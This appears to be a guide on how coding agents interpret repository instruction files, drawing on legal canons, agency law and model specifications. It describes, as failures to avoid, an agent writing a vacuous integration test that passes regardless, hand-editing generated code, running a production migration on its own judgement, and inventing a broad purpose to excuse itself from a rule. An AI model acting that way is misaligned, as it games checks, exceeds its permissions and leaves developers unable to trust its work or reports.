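| R1 | An edit in `api/schema/` | Run `make gen` and commit the output | The command succeeded after the last schema edit, and its output is in the commit |
| R2 | A new endpoint | Add an integration test | The change adds no endpoint, or it includes the test |
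| R3 | New code that outputs a message | Use logging | The change adds no new `print` call |
| R5 | Any change in `generated/` | Make it only through `make gen` | Running `make gen` again changes nothing |

R4 is not on the list because nothing suggests that a release is under way.

The agent renames the field in the schema, which makes R1 due. It then runs the tests, and they pass. An agent without a list is most likely to stop here. The tests pass because the service still uses the old generated code, which has the same old field name as the rest of the program. They would have passed before the edit too, so the result doesn't show whether the agent has carried out R1.

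Because R1 is on its list, the agent runs `make gen`. The tests then fail in three places where the service still reads `phone`, and the agent corrects them. While doing so, it notices that the field's description in the schema still has the old name and corrects that too.

Before the commit, the agent compares the change with its list. It ran `make gen` earlier but edited the schema afterwards, so the output is out of date. It runs the command again, reruns the tests and checks `git status`. The `git status` check matters because R1 has two parts, and an agent that adds files to a commit by name can easily include `api/schema/` and forget `generated/`. The change adds no endpoint and no new message, so R2 and R3 require nothing.

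If `make gen` had failed because the generator wasn't installed, the agent should first have tried to install it, if it had permission. It should not have edited `generated/` by hand, because of R5. If it still couldn't run the command, it could have left the work on a branch with a message like "I renamed `phone` to `phone_number` in the schema, but `make gen` failed because the generator is not installed here. The code in `generated/` still uses the old name. Please run `make gen` and commit the output before merging."

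## Reading a rule by its purpose without excusing oneself from it

R5 in the example repository is "Do not edit `generated/`", yet in Task B the agent runs `make gen`, which rewrites files in that folder. This breaks R5 if "edit" means any change, but not if it means a change made by hand. The second reading makes more sense because hand edits are the ones that cause trouble. The next run of `make gen` overwrites them, and until then the code may not match the schema.

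That argument relies on the rule's purpose, which is the result its developers wanted. The rule's letter is what its words ordinarily mean. Letter and purpose usually lead to the same action, but a change can reach `generated/` in several ways, and the word "edit" doesn't distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless one.

| How the change reaches `generated/` | Is it an "edit"? | Would it cause the trouble? | What the agent should do |
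|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects a line by hand | Yes | Yes | Change the schema instead |
| `make gen` rewrites the files | Arguably | No | Go ahead |
| The agent writes a script that replaces a word in every file | Arguably | Yes | Change the schema instead |
| A formatter runs over the whole repository | Arguably | Yes, the next `make gen` undoes it | Leave the folder out |

R2 leaves room for literalism. Suppose a task adds an endpoint for refunds, so the rule requires an integration test, and the agent writes this:

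```python
def test_create_refund(client):
    client.post("/refunds", json={"order_id": 1, "amount": 5})
```

The test sends a request and ignores the answer. It would have passed before the endpoint existed, because the service would have answered "not found" and the test would not have noticed. A test that serves R2's purpose has to fail when refunds don't work:

```python
def test_create_refund(client):
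    response = client.post("/refunds", json={"order_id": 1, "amount": 5})
    assert response.status_code == 201
    assert client.get("/orders/1").json["refunded"] == 5
```

### Fetching soupmeat

Lawyers have long argued about whether to follow a rule's letter or its purpose. In 1839, the German-American jurist Francis Lieber used a household errand to show that even a simple order needs interpretation. A housekeeper gives a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things the servant understands without being told, including that the money is for the meat and is not a present, that the meat should be the kind this household usually puts in soup, and that he should go to the family's usual butcher and bring back the change.

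Lieber argues that if the housekeeper had spelled out all eight, each would have needed its own explanation. Regina v. Brownlow, an English case from the same year, shows that a very detailed text can still be inadequate. A fireman had died when a steamboat's boiler exploded, and the coroner's finding described the boiler, the engine, the boat and the river at great length. The court still found it defective because it did not properly state when the explosion happened or when the man died.

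A longer AGENTS.md would have the same problem, so an agent needs what Lieber calls common sense and good faith. But Lieber's servant uses them only to work out how to run the errand, relying on facts he knows about the household. If he decided the family would be healthier eating fish, he would also be reasoning about the housekeeper's purpose, but he would come home without the meat.

### Vehicles in the park

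In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about how much a rule's purpose should affect its interpretation. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a car, but people could disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, the wording isn't enough to settle the case, so whoever applies the rule has to consider what the rule should achieve. Hart thought there must still be a core, or nobody could use general words to tell people what to do.

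Fuller replied that people rely on purpose even when a case looks plain. In one of his examples, local patriots want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant for it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late nods off in his seat at three in the morning. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but he isn't asleep yet. Read literally, the rule applies only to the passenger.

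Running `make gen` under R5 falls in Hart's penumbra, and both philosophers would decide it by the rule's purpose. R3, which requires logging in new code, can produce a case like Fuller's truck. Suppose a developer asks for a new script that lists unpaid orders for another program to read from standard output. R3 plainly covers the script and rules out `print`, but Python's logging sends nothing to standard output with the default settings. R3 presumably exists so that developers can filter and search the service's messages, and the list of orders isn't a message of that kind.

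Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can help settle what its words mean, which narrows the disagreement. This still leaves open how certain an agent must be before it sets plain words aside.

### What an agent may take its principal to want

American agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It calls the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. Under §8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of that law that courts often cite, an agent must stay within its authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

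Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, reproduces §2.02, which defines the scope of that authority. The authority covers whatever the principal has designated or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent has to understand both the instructions and the objectives reasonably. It goes by what the principal meant by an instruction if it knows that meaning, and otherwise should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. Its view of the objectives must also fit what the principal has communicated.

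In the casebook's example, someone who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a games console. The American Law Institute explains in its comment on the section that a person who wants something done presumably wants the necessary steps taken too. R1 calls for the output of `make gen`, so it implicitly permits the command to write to `generated/`.

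An agent's knowledge of what was meant can also narrow what an instruction permits. In another example, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands from their conversations that she may do only that. One cheque has a line on the back that makes any endorsement a waiver of all claims against the payer. The casebook leaves the answer to the student, but under §2.02 the manager presumably has no authority to waive those claims, because she knows the photographer meant her only to bank the cheques. Likewise, a coding agent can't use a loophole in a rule's wording when it knows that the team meant something stricter.

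The Restatement also treats permissions and instructions differently. Under §3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The text of §8.09 has no similar provision for instructions. A coding agent can sensibly follow the same approach, stopping to ask when it doubts that a permission still holds, but not treating doubt about a prohibition as a reason to go ahead.

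The Restatement's rules apply to persons, so they don't bind a coding agent, and their reasonable-person standard is harder to apply to a model. People who stretch their authority can be sued or fired, which discourages self-serving readings. A coding agent faces no such penalty, so it needs tighter limits than the Restatement alone provides.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, had a section called "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions". Under that section, a model should consider the intent and context behind the words, but never pursue goals that the instructions did not state or logically require. If an instruction seemed to be a mistake or to conflict with what the user otherwise wanted, the model should lean towards asking before doing anything with serious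 consequences.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as one aim that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage describing two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases that people didn't fully anticipate, which is where they need it most. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model may point out what someone has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

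An agent might suspect that the team would drop R4 if anyone reconsidered it. It can suggest dropping the rule in its final message, but until the team decides, it should update the changelog before a release. Mowshowitz also reports a new note that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. That rules out the script that rewrites `generated/`, even if someone could argue that running a script isn't editing.

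Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases. The document also describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The 2025 version contained the same caveat.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on judgement. It accepts that rules are predictable and hard to manipulate, but generally prefers good values and judgement because rules can't foresee every situation. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and should generally follow a business's unusual, unexplained restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. The same approach suits instruction files, since most of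 their instructions come without a reason, and an agent's failure to think of a rule's purpose is only weak evidence that it has none.

The constitution also warns against reasoning toward convenient conclusions in long tasks. Claude should be especially careful about concluding that an instruction or safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand, and it can report that it can't do a task as specified. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two companies' documents largely agree on how to read instructions. Under both, a model should understand what people mean and may not overrule them based on a guess.

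### Models that take instructions literally

Models differ in how readily they go beyond the literal wording of an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists literal instruction following among the notable features of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The entries for the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't mention it, which is only weak evidence that those models interpret instructions less literally. The guide also warns that if a developer asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the developer wanted Claude to make them.

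Developers can use the system prompt to make a model more or less willing to act on inferred intent. Anthropic provides one passage for telling Claude to infer the likely intent and act, and another for telling it not to change files until someone clearly asks. How freely an agent reads a rule may therefore depend on a system prompt that the rule's author has never seen.

When an instruction includes its reason, the model doesn't have to guess its purpose. Anthropic's example improves an instruction never to use ellipses by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. With that explanation, a model could also avoid other symbols the engine can't read, and could tell that the instruction doesn't matter for a file that nobody will hear. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly advises developers to give the reason behind a request because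 the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent. Neither guide includes measurements. For R5, the words "because `make gen` overwrites it" would settle the question about `make gen`.

### Replacing a rule with judgement

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from writing no comments to matching the surrounding code, which shows when a developer might prefer judgement to a firm rule. In July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the old instruction, which also limited any comment to one short line, was wrong for some requests. Users may have their own preferences about documentation, and very complex code may need a longer explanation. Anthropic kept the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it, and dropped it for newer models because they handle such decisions well on their own.

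The reasoning behind that decision can be put as a comparison. Let q be the share of tasks on which a rule gives the wrong result, and e the share on which the model would go wrong if it used its own judgement. If all the mistakes are equally costly, the rule is better when

q < e

A rule that is wrong on 5% of tasks is better than a model that misjudges 20% of them, but worse than a model that misjudges 2%. As models improve, they misjudge fewer tasks while the rule's error rate stays the same, so a rule that once helped can become a hindrance. Anthropic doesn't give either error rate for comments. When a misjudgement could destroy something, the greater harm can justify a firm rule even if the model rarely misjudges. Similarly, Anthropic advises developers to avoid constraining skills too much, "except in highly important areas".

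Judgement also depends on context. "Match the surrounding code" gives clear guidance in an old module with many comments, but much less in an empty folder.

Whoever maintains an instruction file decides whether to set a rule or rely on the agent's judgement. Anthropic wrote the old rule, so it was free to replace it. An agent that finds "write no comments" in a repository does not have that freedom. It may be able to judge where comments would help, but the team has decided not to rely on that judgement.

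### Inventing a convenient purpose

Purpose rescues badly worded rules, as it does when R5 seems to forbid `make gen`. The trouble is that the agent usually has to supply the purpose itself, and a small change in how it describes the purpose can change the result. Suppose the generator isn't installed in Task B, and the agent is tempted to rename the field in `generated/` by hand. It could explain R5 in at least three ways:

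- Only the generator should write to the folder, so the hand edit is forbidden.
- The folder should always match the schema, so the hand edit is fine if it is exactly what the generator would have written.
- The service should work, so any hand edit is fine if the tests pass.

All three purposes sound reasonable, and each is broader than the one before. An agent can excuse itself from almost any rule by defining the rule's purpose broadly enough, because nearly every rule in an instruction file exists to make the software work. A broader purpose can also make the task easier to finish, which gives the agent a reason to choose it.

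Two habits make it harder for an agent to excuse itself from a rule. The agent should settle on the narrowest purpose that explains the team's wording. R5 names a folder and forbids edits there, which fits the first explanation much better than the third. The agent should also ask whether it would accept the same purpose if that meant more work. If R5 were about keeping the folder consistent with the schema, the agent would have to compare the two after every task that touched either. An agent that wouldn't accept that work has probably picked the purpose because it allows an exception.

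### What reviewers gain from the letter

Even a correct exception causes problems for people who rely on the rule. A reviewer who trusts R5 assumes that everything in `generated/` came from `make gen` and skips it. Suppose a team reviews 50 changes that include generated code, and reading that code takes 10 minutes per change. If one change contains a hand edit and nobody knows which, the reviewers have to read the generated code in all 50, which takes 500 minutes, even if the edit turns out to be harmless.

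If the agent announces the exception, reviewers spend 10 minutes reading one change. Disclosure therefore preserves most of the rule's value to reviewers, provided that exceptions are rare and agents report them reliably.

OpenAI gives a related reason for including default instructions in the 2025 Model Spec. A model could in theory derive some of them from higher-level principles, but doing so on the fly would make its behaviour less predictable.

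### Limits on reading by purpose

When a rule's wording allows more than one reading, the agent can choose the one that fits the rule's purpose. Lawyers' conventions for interpreting texts can help show which readings the wording allows. "Edit" can mean a change by hand or any change, so the agent may run `make gen` without a long explanation. "Integration test" can cover a test that checks nothing or one that checks the refund, so the agent should write the one that checks the refund. In both cases the agent is still following the rule, and a reviewer who knows the rule would hardly be surprised.

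An agent should set aside a rule's clear wording only if it has strong evidence that following it would defeat the rule's purpose or achieve nothing. The agent's own view that the rule is unnecessary is not enough, so at least some of the evidence should come from outside its own reasoning, such as a written reason for the rule, earlier changes that the team accepted, or a plain statement in the request.

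The script that lists unpaid orders passes this test if the older scripts in the same folder print their results and the developer has said that another program will read the list. The agent can then print the list and use logging for everything else, such as a warning about an order the script couldn't load. It should briefly explain the exception in its final message: "Under R3, new code should use logging. I used `print` for the list because the billing program reads it from standard output. All other messages use logging." It should not write to standard output through another function just to avoid the word `print`, because that wouldn't be logging either and a colleague who searched for `print` calls would miss the exception. If the evidence is weaker, the agent should follow the rule as written or ask.

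Prohibitions that protect data or safety need a stricter limit on interpretation by purpose. Suppose an instruction file contains the rule "Never run a migration against the production database", where a migration is a change to the database's structure. An agent might plausibly conclude that its own migration is allowed because the rule exists to prevent data loss and adding a column loses nothing. But the team may also have been worried about locking a busy table, or about a migration that works in testing and fails halfway through on real data.

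The threshold for uncertain conditions shows why the agent should keep to the letter here. Suppose waiting for a developer costs 30 minutes and a damaged database costs 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes. Holding back is cheaper whenever the probability that the prohibition was meant for this case exceeds

30 / (30 + 12,000) ≈ 0.25%

The agent would have to be more than 99.75% sure that the team didn't mean to forbid this migration. It can't be that sure when it is guessing the purpose of a one-line rule, so it should prepare the migration and leave it for someone to run or approve.

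The agent can still use purpose to make such a prohibition stricter, but not to make it narrower. If the file forbids `DROP TABLE`, a command that deletes a database table, the agent should not empty the table with a different command either.

Someone with authority over the database can lift the prohibition, and the agent can help them decide. The Restatement has a suitable standard in §8.06, on conflicts of interest. An agent seeking the principal's consent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, and the consent must cover a specific act or a specified type of act. For the migration, those facts include the table's size, whether the change will lock it, whether a recent backup exists and how to reverse the change. If the developer then approves, the agent may run that migration, but the prohibition still applies to the next one.

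## Which canons of legal interpretation help

Courts use conventions called canons of construction to choose between readings of a text. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes them as "presumptions, not invariable rules", because the wording and context of a statute can outweigh them. Some canons, such as the rule that ambiguity in a criminal statute favours the defendant, protect legal values and have little bearing on an AGENTS.md file. Others describe how people generally use language, and an agent could apply them to an instruction file.

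Each canon of legal interpretation depends on an assumption about how people wrote the text. Lawyers draft statutes carefully and usually try to keep their terms consistent. Instruction files are informal and repetitive, and many people edit them. A canon based on everyday habits of speech should therefore work better on these files than one that depends on careful drafting.

### Four canons that usually help

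Under one canon, a specific provision prevails over a general one when the two conflict. Suppose an instruction file contains "Name functions `like_this`" and later "Plugin hooks use `likeThis`". A plugin hook is a function and can't be named both ways, so under the canon it takes the second style. That is almost certainly right, because people often state a rule first and its exceptions later. But the canon applies only to real conflicts. "Run the tests before you commit" and "For changes to the docs, check the links" are compatible, so an agent that edits the docs should do both.

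Courts also read a text as a whole, using each part to help explain the others. This is the most useful canon for an agent, and it takes only a little extra reading. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), which presents a system that turns instruction files into automated checks, gives the example of "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", which limit the rule to backend tests. Other sections can also explain a vague word. If the architecture section describes the addresses in `api/routes/` as "the public API", a rule that begins "For API changes" probably refers to those addresses.

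*Ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", limits a general term at the end of a list to things like the listed items. *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) gives the example of a statute on "dogs, cats, horses, cattle, and other animals", which might cover sheep but not protozoa. A repository might have the rule "Never commit `.env`, `credentials.json` or other configuration files". Taken literally, this bans `pyproject.toml`, which configures a Python project and belongs in the repository. The two named files typically hold passwords and keys, so under the canon the rule covers only configuration files that contain secrets.

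That reading is sensible, but the agent has to decide what the listed items have in common. The two files might also be on the list because they differ between developers' computers. If a file fits only one of these descriptions, the agent should leave it out of the commit and mention it, because adding a file later is much easier than removing a leaked password from the project's history.

The fourth canon lets a court depart from the words' ordinary meaning to avoid an absurd result. The instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, requires agents to check the output of a certain build task before running "ANY script". If the task isn't running and only a script can start it, an agent that follows the rule literally can never start it. Nobody can have meant that, so the agent may start the task and then check its output before running anything else.

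A court can depart from a statute's text to avoid an absurd result, but not a merely unreasonable one. Clark and Connolly describe a taxpayer who underpaid by $7,000, of which only $700 was due to negligence. The statute set the penalty at 5% of the underpayment, and the Supreme Court applied that to the whole amount, so the penalty was $350 instead of $35. An agent should likewise follow an instruction that is merely inconvenient, such as one that requires running the tests for twenty minutes after a one-line change.

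### Three canons that usually mislead

Under *expressio unius*, naming some things implies that others are excluded. A statute that kept any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" off fenced land arguably did not apply to turkeys. By the same logic, "Do not edit `dist/` or `build/`" would leave an agent free to edit a third folder of generated code. Clark and Connolly warn that the canon assumes the legislature considered "every possible variation". Developers tend to add rules as they run into problems, so a folder may be missing from the list only because it hasn't caused trouble yet.

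An example in ContextCov shows how easily this reading arises. VS Code's instruction file describes four subfolders of `workbench/`, and the excerpt in the paper doesn't rule out others, but the check in the example enforces a rule that `workbench/` "only allows" those four. Yet ContextCov also describes a hypothetical agent working with existing code in `workbench/common/`, which isn't one of them. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. The canon is more useful for permissions, where an agent should also read "if" as "only if".

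Under the presumption against surplusage, a reader gives every word and provision some effect, so that none merely repeats another. Suppose someone adds "Never change generated code by hand" to the example repository, which already has R5, "Do not edit `generated/`". An agent applying the canon could conclude that R5 must cover more than edits by hand, and so forbids `make gen`. More likely, a colleague overlooked R5 or wanted to emphasise it. Even the Supreme Court has accepted that "redundancies are common in statutory drafting". The canon works better within a single short rule such as R3, where the word "new" matters.

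Under the presumption of consistent usage, readers assume that a word has the same meaning throughout a text and that a change of wording marks a change of meaning. VS Code's file uses "components" for parts of the user interface, and later forbids using the "storage keys of another component". If "component" meant the same thing in both places, the rule would not protect the data of program parts that have no interface. The rule seems meant to keep any part of the program from interfering with another's data, so the broader meaning fits better.

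Different words can also mean the same thing. One developer may call the tests in a folder "integration tests" while another calls the same tests "end-to-end tests". The agent should look at the folder and the test commands before deciding that the team wants two kinds of test.

### One sentence and two opposite canons

Two other canons can give opposite answers to the same question. Suppose an instruction file contains this rule:

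"Ask before changing migrations, workflows or scripts that run in production."

Under the last-antecedent canon, "that run in production" describes only the scripts. Under the series-qualifier canon, it describes everything on the list.

| Change | Last-antecedent reading | Series-qualifier reading |
|---|---|---|
| A migration for a test database | Ask | Go ahead |
| A workflow that only labels bug reports | Ask | Go ahead |
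| A script that only developers run | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| A script that runs in production | Ask | Ask |

The Supreme Court has used both canons. One law covered automatic dialling equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers using a number generator, and the Court applied the phrase about the generator to both verbs. In *Lockhart v. United States*, the law listed "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor", and the Court applied "involving a minor" only to the last offence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the choice depends on context, such as the punctuation and whether the listed items are similar. Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language, preferred the series-qualifier canon in *Lockhart*, while Kimble (2018) argued that canons could not clearly settle such a case.

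In the rule about production, the last-antecedent reading is the cautious one, because at worst the agent asks an unnecessary question. But in "You may delete logs, caches or fixtures that no test uses", the agent could delete every log and cache under the same canon. An agent that always used either canon would therefore sometimes take the riskier reading. When it can't tell what the team meant, it should compare how much harm each mistake would do, as with any uncertain condition.

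### Llewellyn's objection

In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that canons come in opposing pairs. For example, under one canon a court should give effect to every word, but under another it may disregard words inserted by mistake. If each side can cite a canon, citing one does not explain why the court chose that side. Doerfler (2022) recalls in *Late-Stage Textualism* that canons were an embarrassment for a long time after this attack.

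The canons later returned to favour. Garner and Justice Antonin Scalia endorsed 57 of them in *Reading Law*, hoping to make interpretation more predictable. Eskridge replied in *The New Textualism and Normative Canons* that a difficult case can involve twelve to fifteen canons that support different readings, so judges can still pick the ones they like. *Justice Scalia's Unfinished Business in Statutory Interpretation* (2025) counts more than a hundred presumptions in use, with no defined method for choosing among them.

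Scalia and Garner, in *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction*, accept that no canon is absolute and that stronger considerations can outweigh any of them. On this view, canons can conflict just as pieces of evidence can. Two canons may also only seem to conflict, because each suits different circumstances. Punctuation or sentence structure can sometimes show which of the two list canons to use.

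These replies justify using canons as evidence, but someone still has to weigh the canons, and an agent could use one as an excuse, just as it could use a conveniently broad purpose. An agent can reasonably use canons to find readings it might have missed. To choose between those readings, it should look for other evidence, such as past changes or the rule's stated reason.

### Tests of canons on rules for AI

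*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether canons make models agree more about what a rule requires. The study adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations when the models had no guidance on interpretation.

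They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and ran them on 5,000 conversations. The models judged each rule without guidance and under twelve interpretive strategies, ten of them based on individual canons. For a conversation s, the researchers measured disagreement as entropy,

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of models that give the answer y, which is yes or no. The result is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. The table averages the published results over the five rules for five of the canons.

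| Canon given to the models | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The specific prevails over the general | 0.60 |
| Consistent usage | 0.58 |
| Read the text as a whole | 0.57 |
| Naming one thing excludes others | 0.55 |
| No word is surplus | 0.52 |

All twelve strategies reduced average disagreement, though a few increased it slightly for particular rules. Some of the reduction may have come from a warning that rules can be ambiguous, which the models received only in prompts that included a strategy.

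The two canons at the bottom of the table produced the most agreement, but both can mislead an agent in a repository. The experiment measured whether the models agreed, not whether they interpreted the rule as its author intended. Five models that all interpret R5 as forbidding `make gen` would score a perfect 0. The models also saw only one rule at a time, so they had no neighbouring rules to consider when applying a canon.

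In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote rules to reduce disagreement among the twelve strategies when a single model applied them. Disagreement over "minimize long-term risks for humanity" fell from 0.337 to 0.016 when the rule instead required the model to "prioritize actions that reduce" those risks. But a rewrite can make a rule clearer and still change its meaning. Another rewrite of the same rule required every response to include a song or rhyme promoting safety.

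*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) examined how surrounding rules affect a model's judgement. Six models judged 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, with the rules shown either one at a time or all together. Verdicts changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient when the models saw all the rules. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

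The study had no answer key, so some of the lenient verdicts may have been right. The study still gives an agent reason to be careful when it reads a file as a whole. Other rules can help explain what R1 means, but they don't excuse the agent from running `make gen`. Making a model go through every rule in a single response helped three models and made two worse, so a separate check is safer for an important rule. Stating priorities and exemptions in the rules made one model's verdicts more consistent.

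Models also differ in how literally they read a rule. All five models in the 2025 study tended to read rules broadly. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models judged customer-support conversations in Korean, including 36 cases where a client described an exceptional situation only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models. A developer who switches models may therefore get a different reading of the same file.

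No published study seems to have tested canons on repository instructions. ContextCov comes closest because it uses headings to determine what each rule covers. Agents complied with 88.3% of constraints when they used it and 67.0% when they had only the instructions. But the system also blocked forbidden commands and reported violations to agents, so the gain may have little to do with headings. The verdicts on individual canons therefore rest mainly on how developers write instruction files, and a team should test them on its own rules.

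### Where the comparison with law fails

A court generally has to decide a case without asking the legislature what it meant, and some of the legislators may be dead or may have wanted different things. A coding agent can often ask a maintainer, who can answer in a sentence and amend the file within minutes. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that agency law sometimes even requires an agent to seek clarification.

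Models don't reliably use this advantage. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined five cases with ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. None of the models told the user that the instruction was ambiguous. Some chose the less risky meaning, but apparently by luck.

Perhaps the models didn't notice the ambiguity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding ambiguous policies, using examples designed to look clearer or vaguer than they were. Asking a model to rate the wording failed, but comparing simulated readers' decisions on specific cases worked. An agent can do something similar by applying each plausible reading to the change it is about to make. The ambiguity matters if the readings lead to different actions.

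Canons also depend on a shared practice. Courts may assume that legislators draft laws with the canons in mind, which gives a canon some authority even when it doesn't match ordinary speech. Developers who write an AGENTS.md share no such practice with the agent. Court decisions can also guide later courts, but an agent may start its next session with no record of how it read a rule today.

If nobody is available, the agent can use canons to help choose a reading, then suggest clearer wording in its final message. For the rule about production, it might write, "I asked about every migration because I wasn't sure whether 'that run in production' applied only to scripts." But if nobody answered, it should leave the migrations unchanged and explain that they need approval. It should not change the rule to match its own reading. A maintainer can decide what the rule should mean and correct the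 file for later sessions.

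## Acting when a rule conflicts with the request, another rule or the code

An agent may work out exactly what a rule requires and then find that the request, another rule or the existing code calls for something else. Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Let S(i) be the set of ways to do the task that comply with instruction i. Two instructions conflict only if

S(i₁) ∩ S(i₂) = ∅

so that nothing the agent could do would satisfy both. A rule whose condition is false excludes nothing, so it can't conflict with anything. If a developer wants a bug fixed and the changelog left alone, R4 is no obstacle, because it applies only before a release.

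A request can also provide what a rule requires. OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md has the sample rule "Ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies". A developer who writes "add `httpx` and use it for the payment calls" has already approved that dependency, so the agent can install `httpx` without asking. It would still have to ask before adding another library the developer didn't mention.

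### When the request contradicts a rule

Codex has had the clearest order of precedence. The passage that OpenAI added with *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)* ranks direct instructions from the system, developer or user above AGENTS.md. The reworded version in *Add hierarchical agent prompt (#8996)* keeps that order, although Codex may not give this version to models by default. The wording on the AGENTS.md website is stronger: "explicit user chat prompts override everything."

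Anthropic's guide to CLAUDE.md does not rank the file against the request. When Xu and Wu (2026) tested Claude Code in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, it was still sending a message that CLAUDE.md overrides default behaviour. That message ranks the file above the model's habits but doesn't cover requests. Putting the request above the file, as Codex does, is a sensible default in Claude Code too, because the developer knows the task and the rule's author had to guess at it.

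A rule still applies when the request doesn't mention it. Most requests, including all three tasks in the example repository, mention none of the rules. If a rule applied only when someone repeated it in a request, there would be no point in writing it down.

Suppose an instruction file contains "Before you commit, run the tests" and the user says "Quick fix, skip the tests". The user's request makes a narrow exception to the rule.

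| Request | Run the tests? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the order total" | Yes | The request doesn't mention tests |
| "Quick fix for the order total" | Yes | A small change can still break something |
| "Quick fix, skip the tests" | No | The developer has made an exception |
| "Fix the order total, but don't touch the tests" | Yes | The agent can run tests without editing them |

If the tests take an hour, "quick" might mean that the developer can't wait that long, and the agent could ask. The exception in the third row applies only to the tests and only for this task, so the agent still runs the formatter if a rule requires it. If a hook blocks the commit until the tests pass, the agent should tell the developer and leave the hook on. The final message should include "I did not run the tests".

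For a new endpoint, "skip the tests" could mean not running them or not writing them. It probably means both, so the agent leaves out the integration test that R2 requires and reports that it is missing.

Some rules protect people who aren't in the conversation. OpenAI's sample instructions for a payments team include "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel" (rotating a key means replacing it). This rule still applies when a developer asks for a new key. If the developer adds "no need to tell security", the request contradicts the rule and prevails under Codex's order of precedence. But the developer may not have the authority to waive a rule that protects colleagues. The agent should point out the rule and find out whether the security team has agreed before it replaces the key.

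### When two rules contradict each other

Both versions of the Codex passage give a deeper AGENTS.md precedence over a higher one. According to OpenAI's guide, files closer to the working directory "override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt". According to the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the edited file takes precedence. These descriptions differ when a session starts in `services/payments/` and the agent edits `services/search/`. The payments file comes last in the prompt but doesn't cover the search service, so the agent should go by the location of the edited file rather than prompt order.

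A deeper file overrides only the instructions it contradicts, so the root file's instruction to run `npm run lint` still applies to the payments service.

Claude Code also puts files from higher folders first, but Anthropic explains that the files are joined "rather than overriding each other". If two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". When a developer's personal rules conflict with the project's rules, Claude may likewise follow either, even though the personal rules load first.

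When a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, the agent should normally follow the project rule for anything that ends up in the repository, because colleagues have to work with the result. For example, OpenAI's sample personal file includes a preference for `pnpm`, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. In a project whose rules require `npm`, following that preference would add a second lockfile that nobody else maintains. A personal rule about answer length affects only the developer, so the agent can follow it in any project.

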